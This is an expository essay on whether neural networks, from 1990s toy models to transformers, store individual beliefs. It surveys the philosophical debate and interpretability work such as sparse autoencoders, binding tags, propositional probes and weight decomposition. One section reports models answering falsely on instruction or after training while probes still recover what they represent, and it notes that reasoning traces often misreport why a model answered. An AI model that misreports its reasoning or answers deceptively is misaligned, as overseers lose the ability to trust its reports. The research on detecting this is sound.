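Network A stores everything it has learned in 73 numbers: 64 weights from the inputs to the hidden units, 4 weights from the hidden units to the output, and 5 biases. An input unit that is off passes nothing on, so a proposition's code determines which numbers contribute to its answer. The answer to "Dogs have fur" depends on 41 of them. Seventeen numbers contribute to all sixteen answers, and another 48 contribute to between five and ten answers each. The remaining eight, the weights from input units 9 and 10, contribute to none. So no number contributes to only one answer. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of a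 particular proposition played a causal role in the network's computation.

The codes also make Network A a less convincing example. Every feature that dogs and cats have, such as fur or legs, has a code with at least four 1s, while the features that only fish have, such as gills, have codes with just two. A network could therefore get all sixteen propositions right by answering "true" whenever a dog or cat is paired with a code containing four or more 1s, or a fish with a code containing two. The same rule gives the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales". Network A may have learned something more complicated, but its training set didn't require it to.

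If the network did learn this rule, it works out "Dogs have fur" the way a pocket calculator works out 7 × 8 = 56, without keeping that fact in a separate place. But much of what people remember can't be worked out from a rule. A network that knows Schrems's date of birth, for example, must have stored it somehow. Ramsey and colleagues fairly describe their networks as tiny toys built to illustrate a point, but these networks show less about memory for arbitrary facts than they appear to.

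### Network B and what believers have in common

Ramsey and colleagues trained a second network, B, in the same way as the first, A, but added one proposition, "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, this proposition would be a new node that anyone could point to. But A and B differ in many numbers throughout, and these differences don't correspond to the proposition that only B learned.

In everyday psychology, "believes that dogs have fur" is what philosophers call a projectable predicate, one that can appear in lawlike generalizations. For example, people who have heard that a policeman arrested a hippie will probably remember that he did. Networks A and B both represent the information that dogs have fur, as would any number of other networks trained on a few more or a few fewer propositions. Ramsey and colleagues also conclude that these networks share no projectable feature describable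 in the language of network theory, so that to a modeler, the networks that "believe" that dogs have fur are a miscellaneous collection.

The comparison between the two networks is confounded, because networks that start from different random weights will generally end up with different weights even if they learn exactly the same propositions. Much of the difference between A and B may therefore be unrelated to the proposition about eggs.

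Someone could also add the new belief to Network A by hand. The code for "Fish have eggs" is 11110000 11001000, and it is the only one of the seventeen that turns on input units 9 and 10. Setting the eight weights from those units to the right values would make "Fish have eggs" produce the same hidden activity as "Fish have scales", which the network accepts. The network would then accept "Fish have eggs" too, and its other sixteen answers would not change. The same method would make Network B reject "Fish have eggs", by matching its hidden activity to that of "Fish have legs". The method works only because of how the propositions happen to be coded, and it would fail for "Dogs have fur", which shares all its input units with other propositions. Even so, it shows that one belief can be changed selectively without being stored separately, because the answer about eggs continues to depend on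 dozens of numbers that also affect the other answers.

Smolensky answered the claim about shared features in a 1995 paper on the projectable predicates of connectionist psychology. He argued that networks with the same belief do have something in common that network theory can describe. A network without hidden units shows how that could be true. It accepts a proposition when

b + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₆x₁₆ > t

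for some threshold t. The x's are fixed by the proposition, so this is a condition on the weights and the bias. If each possible network is a point in a space with one dimension for each weight and one for the bias, then all the networks that accept the proposition lie on the same side of a flat boundary. Adding hidden units makes the boundary curve, but there is still a definite region.

One might object that this only restates that all these networks answer "true". The objection has some force, because psychologists who group people by what they believe hope to find much more in common than a shared answer. But the region can be used to predict some things, such as which small changes to the weights would reverse the answer, and that is more than one would expect from a miscellaneous collection of networks.

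### Three places to look for a belief

Ramsey and colleagues had heard many objections before they published. They devote most of their replies to the objection that networks like theirs do code propositions discretely, but not obviously. Critics had developed this objection in three ways.

One objection was that the discrete code might be hard to see. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, so that someone reading through the memory would have trouble locating the sentence. Yet a person who knew the system well enough could erase that sentence and leave the others alone. Ramsey and colleagues concede that they have no argument against a hidden code like this in a network, and that finding one would seriously undermine their case. They reply that the mere possibility doesn't threaten their case, and that critics must give some reason to think such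 a code is likely. That was a reasonable request in 1990. It also means that discoveries inside networks could still undermine the argument, and many researchers now search language models for such codes.

Other critics suggested that a belief might be a pattern of activity in the hidden units. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take on the values (21, 75, 73, 12). Each proposition produces its own set of four values, or point in a four-dimensional space. Ramsey and colleagues answer that these patterns don't last long enough. People hold standing beliefs, such as that kangaroos are marsupials, for years, but the pattern for a proposition exists only while the network is processing it. Network A can also have only one pattern at a time, while a person has an enormous number of beliefs at once.

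This is a good reason not to identify standing beliefs with patterns of activity, but it doesn't apply to active judgments, which come and go in people too. Egan sees no reason why a single account should cover both, and notes that the older symbolic models don't provide one either, because they have too few data structures to give each standing belief its own. Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, later developed a different version of the idea about activity, in which clusters of patterns carry content rather than single patterns.

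The remaining suggestion, which Ramsey and colleagues credit to Ned Block and Frank Jackson, was that a belief is a disposition to produce a pattern. A sugar cube is disposed to dissolve even when it is dry, and Network A is disposed to produce a certain pattern for "Dogs have fur" even when nobody is asking about dogs. Dispositions last as long as beliefs do, but Ramsey and colleagues object that the network's dispositions are not separately active. Clouseau can use his belief about the train without using his belief about the hotel. When the network responds to one proposition, however, it also has dispositions to respond to fifteen others, and Ramsey and colleagues can make no sense of the claim that one of these took part in the response and another did not.

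This reply matters most of the three because it would apply to any distributed network, however large. But Network A is a poor test of it. Clouseau combines several beliefs to reach a new one, whereas Network A takes in one complete proposition and returns a verdict without first working out anything about the other fifteen. So the question of which belief it used may have no good answer simply because the network does so little reasoning. Showing that distributed storage is the cause would require a network that combines several of the things it has learned.

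### Critics of the step from storage to causes

Egan finds a gap in an early step of the argument. Egan accepts that many networks have no discrete part that represents a single proposition. It doesn't follow that the representation of a single proposition has no effects, because a representation can be spread across a network and still be a cause. Sciences often identify causes that look like arbitrary collections at a lower level of description. Egan's example is the gene for sickle cell anemia, which geneticists treat as a cause of the disease even though, Egan says, biochemists have not characterized it. The example is odd, since biochemists in the 1950s traced the disease to a single changed amino acid in hemoglobin. The general point still holds, because many other causes do look like arbitrary collections at a lower level.

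It is less clear that Egan's point answers the Clouseau problem. Ramsey and colleagues can agree that everything stored in Network A has effects. They object that it all acts together, so nobody can say that one stored proposition contributed to an output and another did not.

Forster and Saidel (1994) challenge this argument in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*. They take the argument to assume that if the units and connections that encode one representation are active, every other representation encoded in them must be active too. They present a network as a counterexample. Egan describes it as a very simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single representation, even though that representation is spread out.

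A defender of Ramsey and colleagues could say that any separable representation in such a network is not really distributed. That would protect the argument, but it would also make it true by definition that distributed networks have no separate beliefs. The interesting question would then be whether any network that people actually use is distributed in that sense.

The philosopher Andy Clark proposed a way to tell which belief caused an action without finding the belief inside the network. As Stich explains in *Do True Believers Exist?*, the proposal counts a belief as a cause if the agent would not have acted without it. Suppose that someone sees a car crash and dials 999, the British emergency number. They would not have dialed without the belief that there had been a crash, but they would have dialed without the belief that cats have fur. By Clark's test, only the first of these beliefs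 caused the call, regardless of how the person's brain stores them.

Stich replies with a case in which Clouseau relied on his belief about the train and never thought of the hotel. Without that belief, he might well have remembered the hotel and reached the same conclusion, so Clark's test would wrongly imply that the belief about the train was not a cause. The example defeats the simple version of the test, but it has little to do with networks. The same problem arises whenever there is a backup cause, as when a second assassin would have fired if the first had missed.

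Clark's test is also difficult to apply to networks. Applying it to Network A requires knowing how the network would behave without the belief that dogs have fur. Many different settings of the 73 numbers would make it reject that proposition, and they may differ in what else they change. The test gives a definite answer only if there is a best way to remove the belief. Clark's way of identifying what a belief does therefore depends on selective change, even though it doesn't require separate storage.

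### Critics of the assumptions about common sense

Stich reads Clark as also rejecting the other premise, that people ordinarily assume propositional modularity. In *Dealing in Futures*, Clark argues that using a sentence to say what someone believes doesn't commit the speaker to anything like a sentence in that person's head. People also use sentences to describe geology and cooking without expecting to find sentences in rocks or soup. Clark holds that talk of beliefs may describe a whole organism's abilities, with no particular inner part matching each belief.

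Egan reaches a similar result without giving up the idea that beliefs are inner causes. On Egan's "minimalist" reading, people assume that beliefs are inner states that have meaning and cause behavior, but assume nothing about how the brain or any other mechanism produces them. Egan's best evidence is that children can explain what people do by their beliefs and desires by about age six, yet show no sign of having an opinion on whether each cause must have its own discrete part. The assumptions in Egan's reading could still turn out false. For example, if Martian scientists were moving people's limbs by remote control, those people's own beliefs would not be causing what they did.

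Bogdan, in *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, turns the same thought into a dilemma. If propositional modularity describes only how people talk about beliefs, almost any machinery could implement it, much as transactions on paper implement exchanges of money, and no discovery about networks would refute it. If it describes the machinery itself, a network could refute it, but there is no good evidence that ordinary people believe it. Corbí (1993), in *Classical and Connectionist Models*, takes the middle position that people treat beliefs as discrete to some degree but also as partly dependent on one another.

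Stich came to share some of these doubts. In *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism* (1994), he writes that nearly everyone in the debate, himself included, had acted as though they could determine what ordinary people assume about beliefs by reflection alone. He thinks that if the dispute really depends on those assumptions, it needs serious empirical work.

Stich also lost confidence in the final step of the argument. Even if people are wrong about many properties of beliefs, it doesn't follow that beliefs don't exist. William Lycan had suggested that "belief" might refer to an inner state that has only a few of the properties people usually ascribe to beliefs. Ramsey and colleagues dismissed this in 1990, saying that by the same reasoning phlogiston might exist and be oxygen. Stich later called that response a mistake. He came to think that there is no correct account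 of what a term refers to when the theory it belongs to is seriously wrong, and that eliminativism is very likely neither true nor false.

These criticisms seriously weaken the conclusion that people might have no beliefs, but they weaken the claim about networks much less. If a network cannot lose one belief and keep the rest, that is a practical problem whether or not anyone's idea of belief rules it out. For example, a privacy regulator may want a company to remove one wrong date of birth, and the fact that six-year-olds have no theory of how memory works does not help with that.

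### Whether a transformer is a network of this kind

In 1990, some critics of Ramsey and colleagues, including Daniel Dennett, doubted that such networks would scale up to thousands of propositions. Language models have removed that doubt. Others pointed out that someone can tell Henry where the keys are, whereas Network A would need retraining to learn one new fact. A transformer can use a fact that appears once in its prompt, but only training permanently changes what it stores.

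The condition that the network be an account of memory itself is hard to apply to deployed language models. Network A illustrated a theory of human memory, and the rival theory was that people have something more like a semantic network. A deployed language model doesn't have to be a theory of anything. Its weights and activations might still implement a system in which each belief has a distinct role, as a computer's circuits implement a word processor. Knowing that the model is a neural network isn't enough to tell whether they do. If they do, the argument doesn't apply to the transformer, because Ramsey and colleagues exclude networks that merely implement a model with discrete beliefs.

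Transformers come closer to being subsymbolic, since single numbers in the residual stream need not represent anything and single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. But Ramsey and colleagues state the condition in terms of single units and small groups of units. A direction in activation space can involve every unit in a layer and still have a fairly clear meaning, as the direction for the Golden Gate Bridge does. So a transformer could meet the condition as stated and still contain the kind of interpretable states that the condition was meant to exclude. To count as beliefs, those states would also have to express propositions, which the bridge direction does not do.

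A transformer also does more between input and output than Network A. If a prompt mentions both the hotel and the train, information about each can be stored in the vectors of different tokens, and later layers may draw on one more than the other. So it is at least meaningful to ask which one the model used, and researchers have begun to test this. The question is harder when both facts are in the weights and neither is in the prompt.

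The remaining condition is that the code be widely distributed. Transformers clearly meet it in a loose sense, since the things they learn share weights. But Ramsey and colleagues mean it in a stronger sense, that the representation of a particular proposition is impossible to isolate. Shared weights don't establish that. In Olah's example, green has its own direction even though it shares units. A transformer would fail the condition if someone could find a pattern in it that carried one proposition and change that pattern without disturbing other propositions, even if every weight helped to produce the pattern.

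## The view that separate beliefs can be found in a network's activity

Ramsey, Stich and Garon gave no argument against the possibility that a network represents each proposition discretely in a hidden code. Many researchers now look for such codes in language models, usually as directions in activation space. The best argument for this approach is that the same code can look distributed in one set of coordinates and discrete in another.

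Suppose a layer has two units and represents "Greg" by the activity (0.6, 0.8) and "Italy" by (−0.8, 0.6). Both units help to encode both items, so disabling either unit would damage both. When both items are present, the units hold the sum, (−0.2, 1.4), which looks like neither. But the two directions are at right angles, so it is easy to separate them. To read off "Greg", multiply the activity by the "Greg" direction, number by number, and add up the results:

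0.6 × (−0.2) + 0.8 × 1.4 = 1

The same calculation for "Italy" also gives 1. Subtracting the "Greg" direction from the sum leaves (−0.8, 0.6), which is the "Italy" direction unchanged. Describing the layer by these two directions instead of its two units gives a local code, with one item per coordinate.

### Superposition

According to the linear representation hypothesis, language models represent many features, each as its own direction in the model's activity. A feature is any property that the activity tracks, such as the subject of a text. The activity extends further along a feature's direction when that feature is more strongly present, and the contributions of features that are present together add up. Transformers suit this kind of representation because every layer reads from the residual stream by multiplication and writes to it by addition.

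A space has only as many directions at right angles as it has dimensions, and models seem to need more. According to *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026), they represent far more features than they have neurons, which is possible only with superposition. Features that share space in this way interfere with each other. A small example has three directions in two dimensions, spaced 120 degrees apart:

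A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

| Features present | Activity | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| none | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If later layers ignore negative readings, they read A perfectly when it is present alone. When A and B are both present, the layers detect only those two, each at half strength. When all three features are present, they cancel out, and the result is the same as when none is present. The code therefore works well only if the features are sparse.

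Someone can still remove a single feature, since subtracting A from the activity for A and B leaves exactly B. But the reading for B then rises from 0.5 to 1, because A no longer interferes with it. So a change to one feature can affect how strongly the model detects another, even if the change is exact.

Features interfere with each other less in large models, which have many more dimensions. In a space of 10,000 dimensions, an active feature with a random direction typically changes the reading for another feature by only about 0.01. A hundred such features active at once would change it by about 0.1 in total, which is small enough to have little effect on the model.

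### Finding the directions

Nobody knows a real model's directions in advance, and its activity alone is not enough to determine them. Even in the small example, the activity (1, 0) could come from A alone or from A at twice the strength together with B and C. Among such explanations, a sparse autoencoder favors those with few active features.

The encoder takes an activation vector x from the model and computes a score for every entry in a large dictionary:

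z = Ex + c

where the matrix E and the constants c are learned. A sparsity rule then keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero, which gives a list f that consists almost entirely of zeros. The decoder tries to rebuild the original vector from the few entries that remain:

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

where d₁, d₂ and so on are the directions in the dictionary and b is another learned constant. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the loss, ‖x − x̂‖², which is the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. Some versions have no fixed limit on active entries and instead add a penalty to the loss that grows with the scores. As Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) explain in *Weights Read and Write Features*, a rule that limits the number directly makes this penalty unnecessary.

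Suppose the dictionary has learned A, B and C, the encoder uses the same three directions, and only one entry may be active. For the activity (1, 0), the scores are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The rule keeps the first, the decoder returns (1, 0), and the loss is zero. If two entries may be active and the input is A plus B, the scores are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The decoder then returns the right mixture at half strength, and the loss is 0.25. A real autoencoder can reduce some of this interference by learning an encoder that differs from its decoder.

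The dictionary's entries have no names, so researchers label each one by collecting the passages that activate it most strongly and having a person or a language model describe what they have in common. To check whether the passages have anything in common, researchers can run the intruder test, which Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) used in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. A language model is given several passages that activate an entry and one that does not, and must pick the odd one out. Researchers can also amplify the entry's direction while the model is running, as they did with the Golden Gate Bridge, to see whether the model's behavior changes in a way that fits the label.

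In 2024, the largest of these dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million entries, of which about a hundred were active at a time. Chalmers reports that just under half of the entries seemed interpretable, although Claude itself did the interpreting. Just over half of London's 32 boroughs had their own entries. But the dictionaries lost a lot of information. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a test on GPT-4 in which researchers replaced one layer's activity with a 16-million-entry dictionary's reconstruction of it. GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as it had after a tenth of its training.

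By 2026, researchers were using dictionaries to trace how one feature leads to another and to compare a model before and after further training. Some had also moved from autoencoders to transcoders, which use a sparse dictionary to predict a layer's output from its input. But a larger dictionary does not always find new features. When Bushnaq and colleagues compared transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 entries, the number of entries in use grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size, largely because broad features had split into narrower ones. This makes it harder to tell which entries match the model's own features, and two dictionaries for the same model can list different features. Researchers have good evidence that models contain many meaningful directions, but much weaker evidence that any dictionary lists the right ones.

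### Why features are mostly concepts

Most entries that researchers can interpret stand for concepts, such as Rwanda or sadness. A few may stand for whole propositions. Chalmers mentions one that seems to encode that some computer code is unsafe, and suggests that "it is sunny" might have an entry too. Others stand for neither. For example, an entry for sycophancy may track whether the model is flattering someone, which the model could do without having the concept of flattery.

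A dictionary can't have an entry for every proposition, because there are too many. Ten thousand people and ten thousand cities give 100 million propositions of the form "x has visited y", about three times the number of entries in the largest Claude dictionary. Training also favors concepts over propositions, because an entry reduces the loss only when its direction comes up, and a name or a city comes up far more often than any particular claim about the two. A language model can also process a sentence that nobody has written before, and the dictionary could not have learned an entry for that sentence in advance.

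Models must therefore build most propositions from concepts as needed. Suppose a model reads "Greg lives in Italy. Laura lives in Peru." The features for Greg, Laura, Italy and Peru are all active, but they would also be active if Greg lived in Peru and Laura in Italy. If the model answers questions about the text correctly, something else in its activity has to link Greg to Italy. Psychologists and computer scientists call the problem of how such links are made the binding problem.

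### How a model ties Greg to Italy

Feng and Steinhardt (2023) proposed an answer in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* They suggested that the model adds a kind of tag to the vectors for a name and a country that belong together:

Greg + e₁, Italy + a₁, Laura + e₂, Peru + a₂

Here each name stands for its own direction. The tags on the people are e₁ and e₂, and the matching tags on the countries are a₁ and a₂. When someone asks about Greg, the model looks up the country whose tag matches his.

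To test this, Feng and Steinhardt gave a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model texts about two people in two countries. They estimated the difference between the first and second tags by averaging over many texts, so that the particular names and countries canceled out, and used this difference to swap the tags. Without any swap, the model answered at least 99% of questions correctly. Swapping only the people's tags, or only the countries', cut accuracy to between 0% and 3%, as expected if each person now had the other's country. When they swapped both, each pair matched again, and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Random vectors in place of the tags had almost no effect. This is strong evidence that the model used the tags, since general damage to the activity would not explain why a second swap undid the first.

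In one experiment, researchers replaced a model's vector for one country with the vector for a country from a different text. The model changed its answer about the person who lived in the original country but not its answer about the other person. For active judgments about a short text, this is close to the selective change that belief revision requires, and it did not require a separate unit for each proposition.

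Feng and Steinhardt found tags of this kind in every sufficiently large model of two families, but also a question-answering task for which the model used a different method. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reports tests on nine models and ten tasks. Models often find the right item by its position in the list, which works well near the beginning and end but poorly in the middle. They make up for this with two other mechanisms, one that uses the item's partner to find it and one that points directly to the item. A single set of tags is therefore at best part of how models bind concepts.

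### Reading whole propositions

In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (2024), Feng, Russell and Steinhardt used binding to read propositions from a model's activations. They studied Tulu-2-13B, a model with 40 layers and 5,120 dimensions. Each text described two people and gave each one a country, a job and a favorite food, which makes six propositions. The names, countries, jobs and foods each came from a set of between 14 and 60 possibilities.

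They first trained one probe for each category. The country probe, for example, has a direction for every country. Its output at each token is the country with the highest reading, or no country if every reading is below a threshold.

To find the directions that carry the binding, the researchers first erased the difference between the two people's tags, so that the model's answers about who lived where were right only half the time. They then nudged a name's vector in one direction and a country's vector in another, and measured how much the answers improved. The second derivative of this score shows which directions for names match which directions for countries. Fifty dimensions out of 5,120 were enough to capture the binding. The full method finds all the names, countries, jobs and foods in a text, and pairs each country, job or food with the name whose vector is most similar to its own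 in those dimensions.

Feng and colleagues trained the probes only on simple template sentences, then tested them on similar sentences, on short stories that GPT-3.5 had written from the same facts, and on Spanish translations of the stories. The score in the table is the number of propositions on both the true list and the reported list, divided by the number on either.

| Test | Asking the model | Probes |
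|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Short stories | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Templates, with an instruction to answer the opposite | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Short stories, with the same instruction | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories, with the same instruction | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Spanish stories, after training to answer wrongly | 0.00 | 0.68 |

The probes did less well when every proposition had to be right. They produced exactly the six true propositions for 97% of the template texts, 55% of the stories and 26% of the Spanish stories. When Feng and colleagues replaced the binding dimensions with random ones, the score for template sentences fell to 0.33, about what one would get by identifying every item but guessing whom it belonged to.

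The probes combine concepts outside the model, but the model relies on the same information about which items belong together. Swapping the 50 binding dimensions between two names switched the model's own answers accordingly, even in texts about three people. This counts against the objection that the model represents only separate concepts, although it may not have any single vector for "Greg lives in Italy".

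A more serious problem is that the probes' output does not depend on the words "lives in". The probes detect only that Greg is linked to Italy, which counts as "Greg lives in Italy" because living there is the only relation to a country that the experiment allows. They would probably give the same result for "Greg has never been to Italy". The method also works less well when a text describes more people. With three, the similarity measure did not clearly distinguish the second person from the third.

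The results do not show that the model believed the texts either. When told to answer the opposite, it still kept track of what the text said. A person can do the same while lying, but a reader can also keep track of who lives where in a novel without believing the story. The probes detect what the model takes the text to say, which is compatible with either belief or supposition.

Models may also keep such information in several places. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tested this with texts in which objects move in and out of boxes. Probes on Llama-3.1-70B could not reliably read the contents of all the boxes from the vector at the last token, so the model had apparently not put together a complete list there. Finding everything a model currently takes to be true may require looking at many tokens and combining the results.

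### Associations stored in the weights

Everything so far concerns active judgments. A standing belief, such as the one ChatGPT may have about Schrems's birthday, would have to be stored in the weights.

The best-known proposal is that feed-forward layers work as a memory. Leaving out some constants, such a layer computes

output = φ(x · k₁)v₁ + φ(x · k₂)v₂ + …

where x is the vector at the current token and φ is a function that usually suppresses negative numbers. Each k is a "key" that matches some pattern in x, and each v is a "value" that the layer adds to the residual stream when its key matches. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) conjectured that the keys respond to patterns in the text and that the values represent which tokens tend to come next.

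*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an idealized example in which one neuron stands for the Golden Gate Bridge, the output has a feature for "in San Francisco", and a single large weight between them is enough for the model to recall where the bridge is. If models worked this way, an engineer could delete one belief by setting one weight to zero. Superposition makes this unlikely for most facts. The idea still has some support, because *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that a layer's own keys and values are almost as easy to interpret as the entries of a learned dictionary.

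A transformer can be built to store facts separately from the parts that look them up. In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025), researchers constructed feed-forward layers that each held a chosen set of facts, put each layer into a small one-layer transformer, and trained the rest of the network to use it. With some restrictions on the other parts, they could replace the layer with one that held different facts, and the transformer would answer from the new set. But they replaced the whole set at once, and ordinary training may not separate facts from the rest of the network so cleanly.

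Models also differ in where they store facts. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) blocked different layers and measured how much worse models became at recalling facts. Most GPT models and Llama 3.1-8B depended on early feed-forward layers, whereas most Qwen models depended heavily on early attention layers. Even a good method for finding facts in feed-forward layers would therefore miss much of the factual knowledge in some models.

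### Taking the weights apart

Sparse autoencoders break up activations. A newer group of methods does the same to the weights, by writing each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece outputs u, scaled by how far the input extends along v. If each standing belief had its own piece, an engineer could remove a belief by subtracting its piece, even if that changed every number in the matrix.

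There are infinitely many ways to write a matrix as such a sum, so these methods look for one in which any given input needs only a few pieces. The first, attribution-based parameter decomposition, comes from *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). It needed a lot of memory, because each piece was as large as the whole network, and it worked only with carefully chosen settings. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) introduced a method that needs less memory because it uses the small pieces in the formula above. It learns to predict, for each input, how important each piece is on a scale from 0 to 1. During training, it multiplies each piece by a random number between its predicted importance and 1, and requires the network's output to stay about the same. A piece with importance 0 must therefore be removable, wholly or partly and in any combination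 with other such pieces. On small artificial networks whose mechanisms the researchers already knew, the method found those mechanisms.

Christensen and Smith (2025) came closest to isolating a stored fact, in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. They applied the method to GPT-2 small using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and one about Tiger Woods playing golf. In the first feed-forward layer, they found two pieces that were active only for parts of Bryant's name and one that was active only for "Woods". Suppressing the "Woods" piece made GPT-2 much less likely to complete the sentence about him with "golf" but had little effect on unrelated examples.

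Yet GPT-2 still named Tiger Woods when prompted for the most famous athlete in golf. Anyone who believes that Woods is the most famous athlete in golf is committed to believing that he plays it. By the standards of belief revision, Christensen and Smith had not removed that belief, because GPT-2 would still output something that implies it. They had removed an association from the athlete to the sport, but the association from the sport to the athlete was apparently elsewhere.

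In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues split the attention and feed-forward layers of a small four-layer language model into pieces. These layers hold about 28 million of the model's 67 million parameters. Their new version of the method also searches for the combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces that do the most damage, and trains the decomposition to withstand them. It found about 10,000 pieces in use, with an average of 205 needed to process each token. Many had clear roles, such as responding to "and", "or" and "but", or detecting an unclosed bracket. But some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces still changed the output drastically, so the division is not yet fully reliable.

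Researchers edited one piece of a model by hand so that the model would turn every emoticon into a surprised face. The edit worked, and they knew exactly what they had changed. However, they chose emoticons because the model had a few pieces that dealt with almost nothing else. Ordinary training on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects.

The method has not worked as well on larger models. Cao and colleagues applied it to one matrix in each of three models, and its pieces scored about as well as chance on the intruder test in the two largest, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. Their own method requires each piece to be active together with a particular feature of the model's activations. Its pieces scored 0.57 on Qwen-3-8B, where chance is 0.2. Removing the pieces most relevant to a chosen feature was 6.7 times as well targeted as removing random pieces, but it changed the chosen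 feature only about 5% as much as it changed other features.

Cao and colleagues also followed a connection in GPT-2 small from a piece that responds to NBC, ABC and Fox to one that responds to news in general. The model may be using the fact that these are news organizations, but the connection could equally be a loose association between words that often occur together. These studies of decomposed weights have so far isolated grammatical roles and associations between concepts, but not a standing belief that a model can use in different directions and for different purposes.

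### Thought logging

Chalmers brings these lines of research together in a program he calls propositional interpretability, which aims to explain AI systems by their attitudes to propositions. Its central challenge is thought logging, which means building a system that records another system's attitudes over time. A log for a chess program might record the goal of winning, a judgment with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move would win, and then the goal of making that move.

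A complete log is probably impossible, because a system may have endlessly many implicit beliefs. Chalmers suggests recording only active attitudes or only the most important ones, or letting users search for those they care about. A better log would also record which attitudes led to which others, and which mechanisms inside the system were responsible. He expects the work to take decades.

No existing method comes close to producing such a log. Causal tracing, which looks for the layers that matter most for recalling a given fact, and most probes for whether a statement is true require someone to choose the proposition in advance, but a log should also contain thoughts that nobody expected. Sparse autoencoders can find unexpected features, but these are mostly concepts rather than whole propositions. Chalmers considers the propositional probes of Feng and colleagues suggestive because they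 build propositions out of concepts, though only in a fixed format. He proposes combining the two methods, using the autoencoder's dictionary to supply the concepts and binding to show how they fit together.

Neither method would reveal the system's attitude to what it represents. Researchers can train a probe for beliefs about a board game because they know where the pieces are, but they have no such independent record of a model's goals. The steps that reasoning models write out before they answer are an unreliable guide to these attitudes. They are in sentences and sometimes mention goals and probabilities, but they often misreport why the model gave its answer, and they leave a lot out.

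Chalmers does not think his program requires a language of thought, the hypothesis that thinking consists of operations on sentence-like symbols in the head. He thinks a network can have beliefs and desires even if it is not built around them, and that they can still be the best way to explain what it does. His program could therefore succeed even if Ramsey and colleagues were right that networks do not store propositions separately. Its success would then give less support to the idea that separate beliefs can be found in a network, because the entries in a log could be separate even if nothing in the network corresponded to each one.

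A critic could object that propositions are the wrong unit for describing a network. The philosophers Patricia and Paul Churchland have long argued that belief and desire are crude categories from everyday psychology, and AI systems may differ so much from people that they need their own categories. Chalmers accepts that researchers may have to refine or replace the familiar categories. His generalized attitudes allow for contents that are not like sentences. A mouse, for example, may have something like a map of its surroundings. The map can be accurate or inaccurate, so it has content about the world, even if a list of sentences would not express that content naturally.

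This is a good defense of the program, since whatever a network represents will probably count as a generalized attitude of some kind. It gives less support to the view that beliefs are separate. If a model's knowledge of geography were like a map, it would represent Turin's distance from every other city by representing where Turin is. Moving Turin to change its distance from Milan would therefore change other distances too.

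## The view that beliefs belong to the whole system and need no separate parts

In *Reduction of Mind* (1994), the philosopher David Lewis also compared beliefs to a map, to raise the possibility that they do not come in separate units. Suppose someone tears up a sheet of paper that represents, among other things, that Collingwood is east of Fitzroy, a neighboring suburb of Melbourne. If the paper holds a list of sentences, one scrap may contain that information and nothing else. If it is a map, any scrap that shows Collingwood east of Fitzroy also shows their shared border, the street that runs along it, and something about their size and shape. The map also has no natural smallest scrap that would count as one belief.

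Lewis concludes that if the mind represents things as a map does, then "'beliefs' is a bogus plural", and people have beliefs the way they have the blues or the mumps. But he thinks the everyday understanding of belief leaves open whether people's minds work more like maps or more like lists of sentences.

Lewis thought neural networks were even less like a list, and compared them to a hologram of the map. If the hologram is broken, the pieces still show the general arrangement of the suburbs, but in less detail. Transformers are less uniform than this, because Christensen and Smith weakened GPT-2's link from Tiger Woods to golf with little effect on unrelated examples.

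Overlap alone does not prevent things from being distinct. Lewis imagines a neuron that pulses every two seconds, with each pulse causing four seconds of shivering. The shivers overlap, so no moment of trembling belongs to just one of them, but they can still be counted by their causes. Similarly, beliefs that overlap throughout a network's activity could still be separate if each had its own cause in the weights.

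Lewis has no objection to counting every proposition that is true according to the map as one belief, provided that nobody then assumes that a single belief causes behavior. "She turned east because she believed that Collingwood was that way" would mean that she turned because of a whole system of beliefs, according to which Collingwood was that way. On this account, there may be no answer to whether Inspector Clouseau used his belief about the hotel or his belief about the train. Ramsey and colleagues thought such cases threatened the existence of beliefs, but Lewis firmly holds that the whole system is real and is an inner state that causes behavior. He takes its content to be whatever beliefs and desires would make the best sense of the behavior it tends to cause.

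### Real patterns

Daniel Dennett puts less emphasis on inner states. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he compares beliefs to centers of gravity. A ring's center of gravity is in the hole, where there is no metal, but it helps predict when the ring will tip over. Dennett thinks such points should count as real because they help describe real forces. He contrasts them with the center of the smallest sphere that contains every sock he has ever lost, which is just as well defined but useless.

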